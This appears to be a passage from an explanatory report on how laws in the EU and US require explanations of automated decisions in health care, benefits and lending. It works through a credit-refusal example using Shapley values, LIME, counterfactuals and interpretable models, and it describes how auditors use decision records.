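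ONC cited the White House's deregulatory policy on AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the repeal, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The second reason is weak because the requirement had then applied for less than a year, which is little time to show a benefit to patients. A card can also help the hospital committee that chooses a tool, even if nurses never open it. Hospitals can still ask vendors for the same facts in their contracts, though a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

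The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. The regulators recommend giving users, and patients where appropriate, information about a device's purpose, development, performance and limits, and about its logic "when available". The principles are not binding, and they allow that a manufacturer may have no explanation to offer. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a federal statute, gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to explain their software. It exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption.

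### Refusals of care and benefits

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers' decisions on whether to approve treatment, which the Commission's examples leave out. Insurers may use algorithms to review requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The algorithms must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data, and state regulators can inspect them. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related limits in 2025.

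SB 1120 requires insurers to put disclosures about the AI tool in their written policies, not in the letter to the patient. Older California law requires the insurer to tell the patient the clinical reasons for a refusal and the criteria it used. She can then appeal, and in many cases obtain an independent medical review. Clinical reasons are more useful to her than a notice that the insurer used AI, because her own doctor can respond to them. But this works only if the reviewing physician considers her case and does not just sign what the software suggests. SB 1120 also does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

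In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice with reasons, and a hearing, before it ends their payments. Federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, also require a clear statement of the specific reasons for cutting someone's benefits, usually at least ten days in advance. These duties apply whether a caseworker or a formula produced the result. As with credit decisions, the stated reason may be true but not specific enough. A disabled man who is told "your assessed need has fallen" may not know which of his answers led to the cut in his home care hours.

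### State laws on automated decisions

California's privacy agency has also adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses that already use it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must give people notice before it uses the technology. If a person later asks, it must explain the logic involved and the outcome for that person. People can opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

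The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them only if a reviewer understands the output, weighs it against other information and has the authority to change the result. An employer could therefore avoid the duty to explain by giving a recruiter real control. That may well improve the decisions, but rejected applicants would then know less about the software than Article 86 would eventually entitle them to know. The rules also exclude much medical information that other privacy laws protect, so patients will gain less from them than job applicants will.

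Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed its start to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It requires notice when a company uses automated technology that materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job, insurance or health care. If the result is unfavourable, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the company must provide where commercially reasonable. New York City has its own law on hiring software, which relies mainly on bias audits.

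| Rule | Who gets information | What they learn | When | Can the person contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the decision's main elements | In practice from 2 December 2027, later or never for older systems | Only through other laws; she can complain about the system |
| US health records rule (HTI-1) | Clinicians and other users of the software | 31 facts about the tool, none about the individual case | From January 2025 until HTI-5 takes effect | No |
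| FDA principles | Users, and patients where appropriate | Purpose, performance, limits, and logic when available | Since June 2024, voluntary | No |
| California SB 1120 and older insurance law | The patient and her doctor | Clinical reasons and criteria for the refusal | With the refusal | Yes, by appeal and often independent review |
| Medicaid notice rules | The recipient | Specific reasons for the cut | Usually ten days before it | Yes, at a hearing |
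| California automated decision rules | The person affected | General notice, then logic and outcome on request | From 1 January 2027 | Sometimes, through an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The person affected | Use of the technology, then its part in an unfavourable decision | From 1 January 2027; within 30 days of the decision | Yes, by correcting data and asking for human review |

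Of the rules in the table, only California's insurance rules and the Medicaid notice rules combine specific reasons with an established route of appeal. They are also the only ones that both require the organisation to send its reasons without being asked and let the person take the dispute to someone outside the organisation.

### Whether clinicians need explanations or proof

HTI-1 required vendors to provide evidence that a tool works, while Article 86 requires deployers to explain individual decisions. Medical researchers disagree about which matters more in patient care. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations of individual cases give false reassurance.

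Their main example is a heatmap, an image that highlights the parts of a chest X-ray that most affected a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. The highlighted area may cover a large part of one lung, and the heatmap doesn't show what in that area affected the diagnosis. It could be cloudy tissue, the outline of the heart, or a meaningless detail of the image. The doctor has to guess, and she is likely to assume that the model relied on what she would have looked for. A heatmap that highlights the right place can therefore make her trust a diagnosis that the model reached for a bad reason.

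Ghassemi and colleagues would rather test models thoroughly, on patients from different hospitals and groups. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have found them safe and effective. The three researchers still think explanation methods can help developers and auditors look for faults in a model's general behaviour.

The argument is strong for images, where a highlighted region can contain many possible reasons. It is weaker for a model that uses a table of named features, since a doctor learns much more from "high lactate" than from a bright patch. Testing also measures only average performance. A sepsis model may be right about 95% of patients but wrong about one because somebody entered another patient's blood test in his record. A list of the inputs might reveal that error, which no validation study would.

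*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) argues that patients must be able to contest a diagnosis. To do so, they need to know how the system used their data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the system and the clinicians. Most of this information can be given without a heatmap. Performance and bias are assessed through validation, so the two positions have more in common than the dispute over explanations suggests. The repeal of model cards is a problem for both, because doctors cannot weigh test results they never see.

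The case for giving individual reasons is much stronger for a refusal by an insurer or benefits office than for a diagnosis. The person refused wants to know whether the organisation applied its criteria correctly to her, and evidence that its model is right about most other people does not show this. American insurance and benefits law already requires individual reasons for such refusals.

Recent evidence on diagnosis does not clearly support either side. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. The study had too few participants to show how common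 that is. It also measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether an explanation would help a patient dispute an estimate.

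## How explanation methods trace one decision

An explanation of a single score always involves a comparison. To work out how many points an applicant's debts took off her score, a lender must choose another level of debt to compare them with. The main explanation methods make this comparison in different ways, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal even when nobody has made a mistake.

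An invented case shows how this happens. A lender approves applicants who score at least 620. Its reference applicant has a good income, modest debts and no missed payments, and he scores 700. The lender refused a woman who scored 555. Giving him her income alone would lower his score by 20 points, her debt alone by 50, and her missed payments alone by 55. Low income and high debt together lower the score by a further 20 points. The table gives the score for every combination of the two applicants' incomes, debts and payment records.

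| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His | His | His | 700 | Approved |
| Hers | His | His | 680 | Approved |
| His | Hers | His | 650 | Approved |
| His | His | Hers | 645 | Approved |
| Hers | His | Hers | 625 | Approved |
| Hers | Hers | His | 610 | Refused |
| His | Hers | Hers | 595 | Refused |
| Hers | Hers | Hers | 555 | Refused |

### Sharing out the lost points

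The woman scored 145 points lower than the reference applicant. Her income, debt and missed payments separately account for 125 of those points, and the other 20 come from the combination of low income and high debt. To give each feature a single share, the lender needs a rule for dividing those 20.

A common rule comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory on how players who achieve more together than apart could divide their winnings. The lender can treat the three features as players. It starts with the reference applicant, changes his features to the woman's one at a time, and records how far the score falls at each step. It does this in all six possible orders and averages the results for each feature.

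Income lowers the score by 20 points in the three orders where it changes before debt and by 40 in the three where it changes after debt, so its share is the average, −30. Debt lowers the score by 50 points if it changes before income and by 70 if it changes after, so its share is −60. Missed payments lower the score by 55 points in every order, so their share is −55. The shares add up to −145, with the joint effect of 20 points split equally between income and debt.

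For any number of features, the Shapley share of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ ( s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of s features that does not include i, and v(S) is the score of someone who has the woman's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S change before i does. For income there are four such sets: none, debt, missed payments, and both. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes in score when income changes are −20, −40, −20 and −40, so the weighted sum is again −30.

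The Shapley rule avoids the double counting in the method that the Bayreuth court ordered. For the bank customer whose risk score was 0.58, it attributes 0.085 of the score to her missed payments and 0.095 to her recent move. These add up to 0.18, the difference between her score and the score of someone with neither.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version of the Shapley approach, which divides a model's score into shares for each feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the score meets three conditions: the shares must add up to the score, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination. This result shows only that the Shapley rule is the right one for someone who wants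 shares that add up, though people often cite it as a reason to trust SHAP. An applicant who was refused may not care whether the shares add up, because she wants to know what to change.

SHAP also replaces the single reference applicant with an average. It starts from the model's average score across a population and measures how the expected score changes as each of the applicant's features becomes known. Once her income is known, the method should in principle average over the debts of people with similar incomes. This is hard to compute, so the software often assumes that features are independent and averages over the debts of applicants regardless of income.

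Changing one input at a time can create applicants who could not exist. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of a credit limit, the balance owed, and the percentage of the limit in use. The first two determine the third, so changing one figure alone produces an impossible record. They avoid this by changing all three together.

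The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have eight mixtures, but fifty have more than a quadrillion, so software has to sample them or exploit the structure of the model. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, adapts Baseline Shapley, a method that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed in 2020, to refused loans. This method compares the applicant with a single reference, as in the worked case. The paper describes models whose features interact only in pairs. Each pair then needs just four scores, so a model with fifty features needs 4,900, which a computer can produce almost at once.

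### Changing one feature at a time

The lender could skip the averaging and change a single feature, either by giving the reference applicant one of the woman's features or by giving her one of his.

| Calculation | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points he loses with one of her features | 20 | 50 | 55 | 125 |
| Shapley shares of the difference | 30 | 60 | 55 | 145 |
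| Points she gains with one of his features | 40 | 70 | 55 | 165 |

Missed payments rank first when the lender gives the reference applicant her values one at a time, but debt ranks first in the Shapley shares. Both rankings are correct. Her missed payments would do the most harm to an otherwise strong applicant. In her own case debt did more harm, because it came with a low income, which the reference applicant does not have. The bottom row shows how many points she would gain by fixing one problem. Its total exceeds 145 because it includes the 20 joint points twice, once for fixing income and once for fixing debt.

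American lenders have to name the principal reasons for a refusal, but the rules do not specify which of these calculations should identify them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined this choice by analyzing the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. In one of their examples, the choice changes every reason in the letter. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 units equally between the paired factors, giving each 2, so a letter limited to two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the paired factors would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting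 either factor in the letter. If the lender had the applicant's credit use wrong, the letter would not prompt her to check it.

This case seems to favor ranking factors by what the applicant would gain from correcting each one. But Shanklin and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight, while the Shapley rule would assign each factor half the penalty. They conclude that neither the law nor the purposes behind it settle how to treat joint effects, and that a lender has to justify the rule it uses. A cautious lender could compute both rankings and look closely at any factor that is high on one and missing from the other.

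### The nearest approved application

A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have reversed the decision, without assigning each factor a share. If the woman's debt alone were at the reference applicant's level, she would score 625 and get the loan. A clean payment record alone would bring her only to 610, and the reference applicant's income alone to 595, but both together would bring her to 650. So the lender can truthfully tell her that lower debt would have been enough, or that a higher income and a clean payment record together would have been.

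The general method is to search for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x stands for the applicant's details, f for the model and d for a measure of distance, the lender looks for the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 620

The search can also try values other than the reference applicant's. Suppose the woman owes €20,000, the reference applicant owes €6,000, and each €1,000 she repays raises her score by 5 points. She needs 65 more points, so she would have to repay €13,000. If she had no missed payments, repaying €2,000 would be enough.

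The distance measure determines which of these changes is smaller, because someone has to decide how many euros of debt equal one missed payment. A lender can divide each change by how much the feature usually varies among applicants. But this measures how unusual a change is, and the woman cares more about how hard it would be to make.

The woman cannot undo her missed payments, though she can wait until they no longer count. She also cannot always change one feature without affecting another. A better-paid job would raise her income but also reset her time with her employer to zero, and a model that uses both might lower her score. Nair and colleagues suggest limiting the search to features the applicant can more easily change. They also see two difficulties with using the nearest approved point. The lender has estimated the boundary between approval and refusal from data, so its position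 is uncertain. Every applicant also has a different nearest point, which may be hard to explain to customers. Because of the first difficulty, the woman could repay exactly €13,000 and still fall short of 620 if the lender then retrained its model.

Rudin objects that the smallest change differs between people in ways the lender's data do not capture. One applicant could sell a car and repay her debts next week, while another with the same record could more easily find better-paid work. Offering several counterfactuals would partly solve this, since each applicant could choose the one that suits her, but the lender would still decide which ones to offer.

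A counterfactual can also hide an error. The shortest one includes only a reduction in the woman's debt and omits the missed payments on her record, even though they lowered her score by 55 points. If the lender had confused her with someone else and she had never missed a payment, she would have no reason to look for the mistake. The Shapley shares or a plain copy of the data would be more useful to her for contesting the decision.

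### How LIME fits a simple model to nearby cases

LIME is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any model without access to its inner workings. It works in four steps:

1. The software makes up many variants of the case by removing or replacing some of its features at random.
2. It runs each variant through the model and records the score.
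3. It gives each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the real case and σ is a width that the user sets. Close variants therefore count for more.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few features. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

The refused woman has only eight variants, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling. If every variant counts equally, the linear model attributes 30 points to income, 60 to debt and 55 to missed payments. These match the Shapley shares because no interaction involves more than two features. But LIME is meant to give more weight to variants that resemble her. If the weight halves with every feature that changes, the attributions become about 33, 63 and 55. As the weighting narrows further, they approach 40, 70 and 55, which are the points she would gain by improving each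 feature alone. The width of the weighting therefore determines what LIME measures, and an applicant who receives the result is unlikely to know the width.

The linear model also gets her score slightly wrong. With the halving weights, it gives her 557 instead of 555 because a linear model cannot reproduce a joint penalty. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for this error and for choosing its weights by rule of thumb. They found one set of weights that makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values for any model. These weights force the linear model to give the right score for both the reference applicant and the refused applicant.

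A two-point error is harmless, but the error can be much larger if the model bends more sharply. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They recommend measuring how well the line fits the variants and reporting the result to the user. Nair and colleagues think LIME is the wrong tool for refused loans when the applicant is far from anyone who would be approved, because a line that fits near her may be badly wrong near the approved applicants.

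Random sampling adds another source of error in models with many features. Two runs of LIME on the same refusal use different variants and may produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. A lender can reduce it by drawing more variants, which often takes little computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

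LIME has proved useful to engineers, who can tolerate a rough answer. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right on 94% of messages it had not seen before, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were about atheism. An engineer who sees this knows that the model will fail elsewhere, whether the word's coefficient is 0.1 or 0.15. For a refused applicant, a similar difference could change the reason given in her refusal letter.

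### Whom the lender compares the applicant with

So far we have compared the woman only with the man who has 700 points. Other people in the first table would also have got the loan, and comparing her with them gives different Shapley shares.

| Approved applicant used as the reference | Score | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good income, modest debt, no missed payments | 700 | −30 | −60 | −55 |
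| Good income, high debt, no missed payments | 650 | −40 | 0 | −55 |
| Low income, modest debt, missed payments | 625 | 0 | −70 | 0 |

Her debt is the main reason in two of the comparisons and counts for zero in the other, where she is compared with a man who had the same debt and got a loan. That zero doesn't mean her debt was harmless.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much it matters which approved applicants a refused applicant is compared with. They simulated five populations of 300,000 credit records each, trained a model of boosted decision trees, and had it refuse the riskiest 20%. They then compared each of 400 refused applicants per population with 50 people who had only just passed. They drew the 50 at random in one version and chose the people most similar to the applicant in the other. They measured similarity by how often the model's trees sorted both people into the same final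 group.

Switching between the two versions changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov also replaced the trained model with the true formula for default risk, which they knew because they had written the simulation. That changed the leading reason for about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference changed the leading reason much more often than errors in the model did.

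One simulated applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a credit limit of $30,809. The shares below are in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default). Positive numbers count against the applicant.

| | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| References with any account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of credit limit in use | 53% | 27% |
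| Share due to late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Share due to card and other revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Share due to age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When the applicant is compared with the random group, late payments explain more than the whole difference, because other parts of the record count in the applicant's favour. When the comparison is with similar people, who had all paid late too, the main reason is heavy use of credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. They also built strong interactions into the simulation, so the 32% is not an estimate for real lenders.

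The applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file is the second reason when the applicant is compared with the random group. In the simulated population, a short history makes heavy borrowers less risky, which is probably not true of real borrowers. A letter giving "length of credit history" as a reason would describe this model accurately, but almost anyone who received it would wrongly conclude that 24 years was too short.

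A good explanation therefore depends partly on choosing a good reference. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a profile that is at or close to the best value on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone near the cut-off instead. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant, so she needs to know where she fell short of approval rather than of an ideal profile. One of the two methods in the CFPB's commentary also uses applicants near the cut-off. This is a convincing argument against the ideal profile, but it isn't enough to determine which reference to use, because both of the groups that Sudjianto and Burakov compared were near the cut-off.

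Similar people are probably the better reference for an applicant who wants to know what to do next, because they show how someone with her history can still get a loan. They are worse for finding errors. If everyone in the reference group has late payments, the explanation will understate the effect of a late payment that the lender recorded by mistake. A lender should at least choose its reference in advance, so that it can't try several and send the applicant whichever reason it prefers.

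### Models that explain themselves

Most of these difficulties come from the joint penalty of 20 points. Without it, income would lower the score by 20 points, debt by 50 and missed payments by 55, whichever end the lender started from and whatever order it changed them in. Shapley shares, LIME and single changes would all agree. As Nair and colleagues note, dividing up a score is straightforward when the model adds its features together. The lender would still have to choose a reference but would not need a rule for joint effects.

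A scorecard is a model of this kind. Lenders usually build one by sorting each feature into bands, giving each band a value based on how common it is among people who defaulted compared with those who did not, and then fitting a logistic regression. Rudin describes a method that produces much shorter cards for predicting whether released prisoners will be arrested again within three years. One card has five lines about age and past arrests, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A 20-year-old with two previous arrests would score 2 points if no other line applied, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of rearrest.

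A short card is easy to use, but finding the best one is hard. Rudin treats it as a search for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

The designer chooses λ, which sets how much an extra line must reduce the model's error rate to be included. If λ is 0.01, the line must reduce it by at least one percentage point. The number of possible cards may be enormous, and many organisations have nobody who knows how to search them. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake could take away someone's freedom.

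An explainable boosting machine is also a sum, but it is more flexible because each feature contributes a curve instead of a fixed weight. The score can fall steeply between one missed payment and two, for example, and then level off. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring (2025)* describes training in which the software fits a small decision tree to one feature, fits the next feature's tree to the remaining error, and cycles through all the features up to ten thousand times. It then adds up each feature's trees into one curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability (2025)* stresses that the curves explain every prediction exactly, since the model has no other parts.

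These models can also include terms for pairs of features. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect (2025)* writes the general form as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) and so on. The worked case would fit this form exactly, with one curve each for income, debt and missed payments, and a map for income and debt together. A loan officer could look up the woman's 20 joint points on the map without dividing them between the two features. The letter could likewise give "high debt in relation to income" as a single reason.

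The maps can be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that they often contain irregular contours and sudden local changes that nobody can compare with expert knowledge. His alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

Clear curves can mislead people as well. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that a curve does not show its own uncertainty, and that measuring it normally requires retraining the model many times. A bump may be an accident of the data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* adds that several models with similar accuracy can have quite different curves. The curves still explain a refusal faithfully, because they show exactly how the lender's model reached its score, but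 these problems make them weaker evidence about what makes people default.

### What the simpler models cost in accuracy

Rudin says she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a black box. If a complex model has found an important pattern in the data, she argues, a good interpretable model can probably use it too. She adds that complexity also causes mistakes. COMPAS takes 130 or more inputs, and if court staff enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain an error. At the same error rate, about one in twenty forms with five entries would contain one.

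The usual argument for complex models is that they predict better, so simpler ones refuse more loan applicants who would have repaid. *Explainable AI (XAI) (2021)*, a survey of the field, accepts this when the true pattern is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)* similarly finds that additive models lose accuracy where many features interact, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones.

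On credit data, the size of the accuracy gap depends heavily on which simple model is compared. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) trained several models on records of credit card customers in Taiwan. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who defaulted as riskier than a random person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The logistic scorecard scored about 0.719 and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, about 0.775. The difference of about 5.6 points is slightly more than the 3 to 5 points that Kanziga and colleagues cite from a 2015 comparison of 41 methods.

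A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that logistic regression usually does about as well as boosted trees. It is less of a problem for Rudin's wider argument, because a scorecard is one of the simplest interpretable models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites a 2023 test in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost. If that holds generally, most of the scorecard's disadvantage comes from its straight lines and fixed bands, and a lender could recover the accuracy while keeping a readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found explainable boosting machines among the best at predicting quantities. The ranking covers only interpretable methods, so it does not show how far the best of them fall behind a black box.

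Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise in which boosted trees correct a scorecard's errors. This hybrid scored 0.776 on the Taiwanese data, practically the same as XGBoost. But by their measure, the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the result for only 6.3% of the people tested. They also used the hybrid to predict who had a bank account, not who would default, in survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get a result that relied heavily on the correction. People with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely to get one than those with more schooling. A lender using such a model might therefore give its clearest explanations to the people who already find it easiest to deal with a bank.

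Another compromise keeps the complex model but restricts its behaviour. A monotone model can never give someone a better score for having more debt, or a worse one for having a higher income. This would have ruled out the scorecard that favoured people who had just moved house and people who had stayed for many years over those in between. It also makes counterfactual advice safer, since paying off more debt than the lender suggested cannot lower the score. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much the restriction reduced AUC on five public datasets, using three kinds of software for boosted trees. The largest reduction was 2.9%, but on the two largest datasets, one of which had more than 800,000 loans for training, it was 0.2% or less.

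The worst result came from a dataset on bankruptcies of Polish companies, where Koklev had restricted 41 of 64 features. The error in the predicted probabilities also rose by about 13% there. Judging by the other four datasets, consumer lenders would lose less accuracy. But a monotone model can still consist of hundreds of trees with joint effects. The model in the worked case is monotone, and the lender still had to choose between several explanations of its decision.

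Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations test whether they need a black box. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem. The Taiwanese figures suggest that the milder rule would need to specify which interpretable models to test. A lender that reported only the scorecard's 0.719 could make XGBoost look necessary, even if an explainable boosting machine would have done as well.

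## What a decision record contains and which rules require it

Suppose the woman with 555 points complains that she has never missed a payment. Her Shapley shares show that missed payments took 55 points off her score, but not how those missed payments got into her file. To find out, an auditor has to trace the refusal back to the data, the model and the staff behind it. *Response to Consultation*, which the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER sent to the Financial Stability Board, calls the ability to do this "reconstructibility" and treats it as separate from explainability, which concerns how the model works.

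The auditor needs both the trace and the explanation. Even an explanation that accurately describes how the model reached its score can be based on the wrong person's credit history, so the auditor needs the trace to check which file the model used. A trace alone might show that version 4.2 of the model produced a score of 555 from a credit file retrieved on 3 March, but not whether debt or missed payments mattered more. Without knowing that, the auditor could not tell whether the refusal letter gave the right reasons.

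### The record of one refusal

A decision record contains both the trace and the explanation. The lender might store the following about the woman's application. Details that did not appear in the worked case are invented.

| Field | What the lender stores | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income of €24,000, debts of €20,000, two missed payments | Run the model again |
| Sources | Income from her form, the rest from a credit agency's file retrieved on 3 March at 10:02 | Check that the data are correct and hers |
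| Model | Version 4.2, its settings, and a copy of the program | Use the same model the lender used |
| Score and cut-off | 555 points, with 620 needed under the policy of 1 January | Check that the lender applied its own rule |
| Explanation | Shapley shares of −30 for income, −60 for debt and −55 for missed payments, compared with the applicant who scored 700 | Repeat the calculation |
| Reasons sent | A copy of the letter of 5 March, which gives debt and missed payments | Compare the letter with the explanation |
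| Human review | An officer opened the file on 4 March at 14:10 and confirmed the refusal at 14:16, with a note | Judge whether anyone considered her case |
| Later events | Her complaint, any correction, and any new decision | See whether the lender put a mistake right |

The record has to contain the inputs the model actually received. If the woman had left her income blank and the software had filled in an average, a copy of her form would not be enough to reproduce the score.

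In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists the usual contents of such records, including the model's version and settings, the inputs and their source, the output, and the user who logged the event. The list does not mention a cut-off, a reference applicant or a letter, probably because the guide has to cover uses as different as insulin pumps and staff promotions. For promotions, AESIA suggests also storing the assessors' notes and the justification for each decision.

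Human review is the hardest part to record well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the woman's case, it would help to know what the officer saw on the screen and whether he had the authority to approve her. He confirmed the refusal six minutes after opening the file, which does not prove that he thought about it, though a gap of six seconds would have suggested that he had not.

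### Rerunning the refusal

An auditor can start by running the stored inputs through the stored model. The result should be 555, the score in the record. If it is 610, which the model gives to someone with her income and debt but no missed payments, the auditor might suspect that a member of staff added the missed payments after the model had run. The record might also name the wrong version of the model.

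A matching score does not mean the inputs were correct. If the missed payments belonged to another customer, rerunning the model on them would still produce 555. The auditor has to compare the inputs with the credit agency's file, and the file with what the woman says.

Next, the auditor recomputes the explanation using the stored reference, and the shares should match those in the record. If the lender had recorded only that it used Shapley values, the auditor might pick the approved applicant with 650 points as the reference, which would give her debt a share of zero. The auditor could not then tell whether the lender had made an error or used a different reference. A lender that uses LIME must also store the random variants it generated, or the settings needed to regenerate them.

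The auditor next compares the letter with the explanation, in which income has the smallest share. If the letter gave low income as the main reason, the two would conflict. This can happen without any dishonesty, because lenders often use a table to turn features into standard phrases, and one wrong row could put the same false reason into thousands of letters. If the officer refused her for a reason of his own, that reason should appear in both his note and the letter.

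The auditor repeats these checks on many records, because a single case is weak evidence of how common a fault is. If 2% of letters give a wrong reason, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 150 records, the chance falls to about 5%. The auditor should draw the sample, since the lender could leave out records that show faults.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
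|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model | A changed score or input, or the wrong model version | Inputs that were false from the start |
| Compare the inputs with their sources | Another person's data, or a copying error | Errors in the source itself |
| Recompute the explanation | A faulty calculation, or an undisclosed change of reference | A poor method that the lender applied correctly |
| Compare the explanation with the letter | Wrong or generic reasons | Reasons that are accurate but useless to the applicant |
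| Sample many records | Frequent faults, or officers who never overrule the model | Rare faults, and decisions that nobody recorded |

### What the records leave out

A large sample can also reveal that a lender refuses one ethnic group more often than another, but only if the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to. Decision records often omit this information. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so auditors may have to estimate it from names and addresses. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

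Even a complete set of records would not show whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they never got the loans. The lender could estimate this by lending to a small random group of people below the cut-off and seeing how many repay, but that costs money. The records also leave out people who never applied because an advertisement did not reach them or a member of staff put them off.

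The records also describe only the model the lender chose. To find out whether another model would have predicted defaults just as well while refusing fewer people from one group, an auditor has to build or obtain that model and test it.

### Documents about the whole system

The auditor needs documents about the system to judge whether the lender should have used version 4.2 on this applicant. A model card, like those under the HTI-1 rule for clinical software, covers the model's purpose, performance and risks. A datasheet describes the model's data, including where they came from and how they were selected and cleaned. If the datasheet shows that the training data contained only salaried employees, a score for a self-employed applicant deserves less trust, even if every field in her decision record is correct.

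An inventory lists all the models an organisation uses. It can show, for example, that the bank still runs an old version in one branch, or that three models depend on the same faulty data. In November 2025 the international standards body ISO (2025) published a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system, which could make such documents easier to compare.

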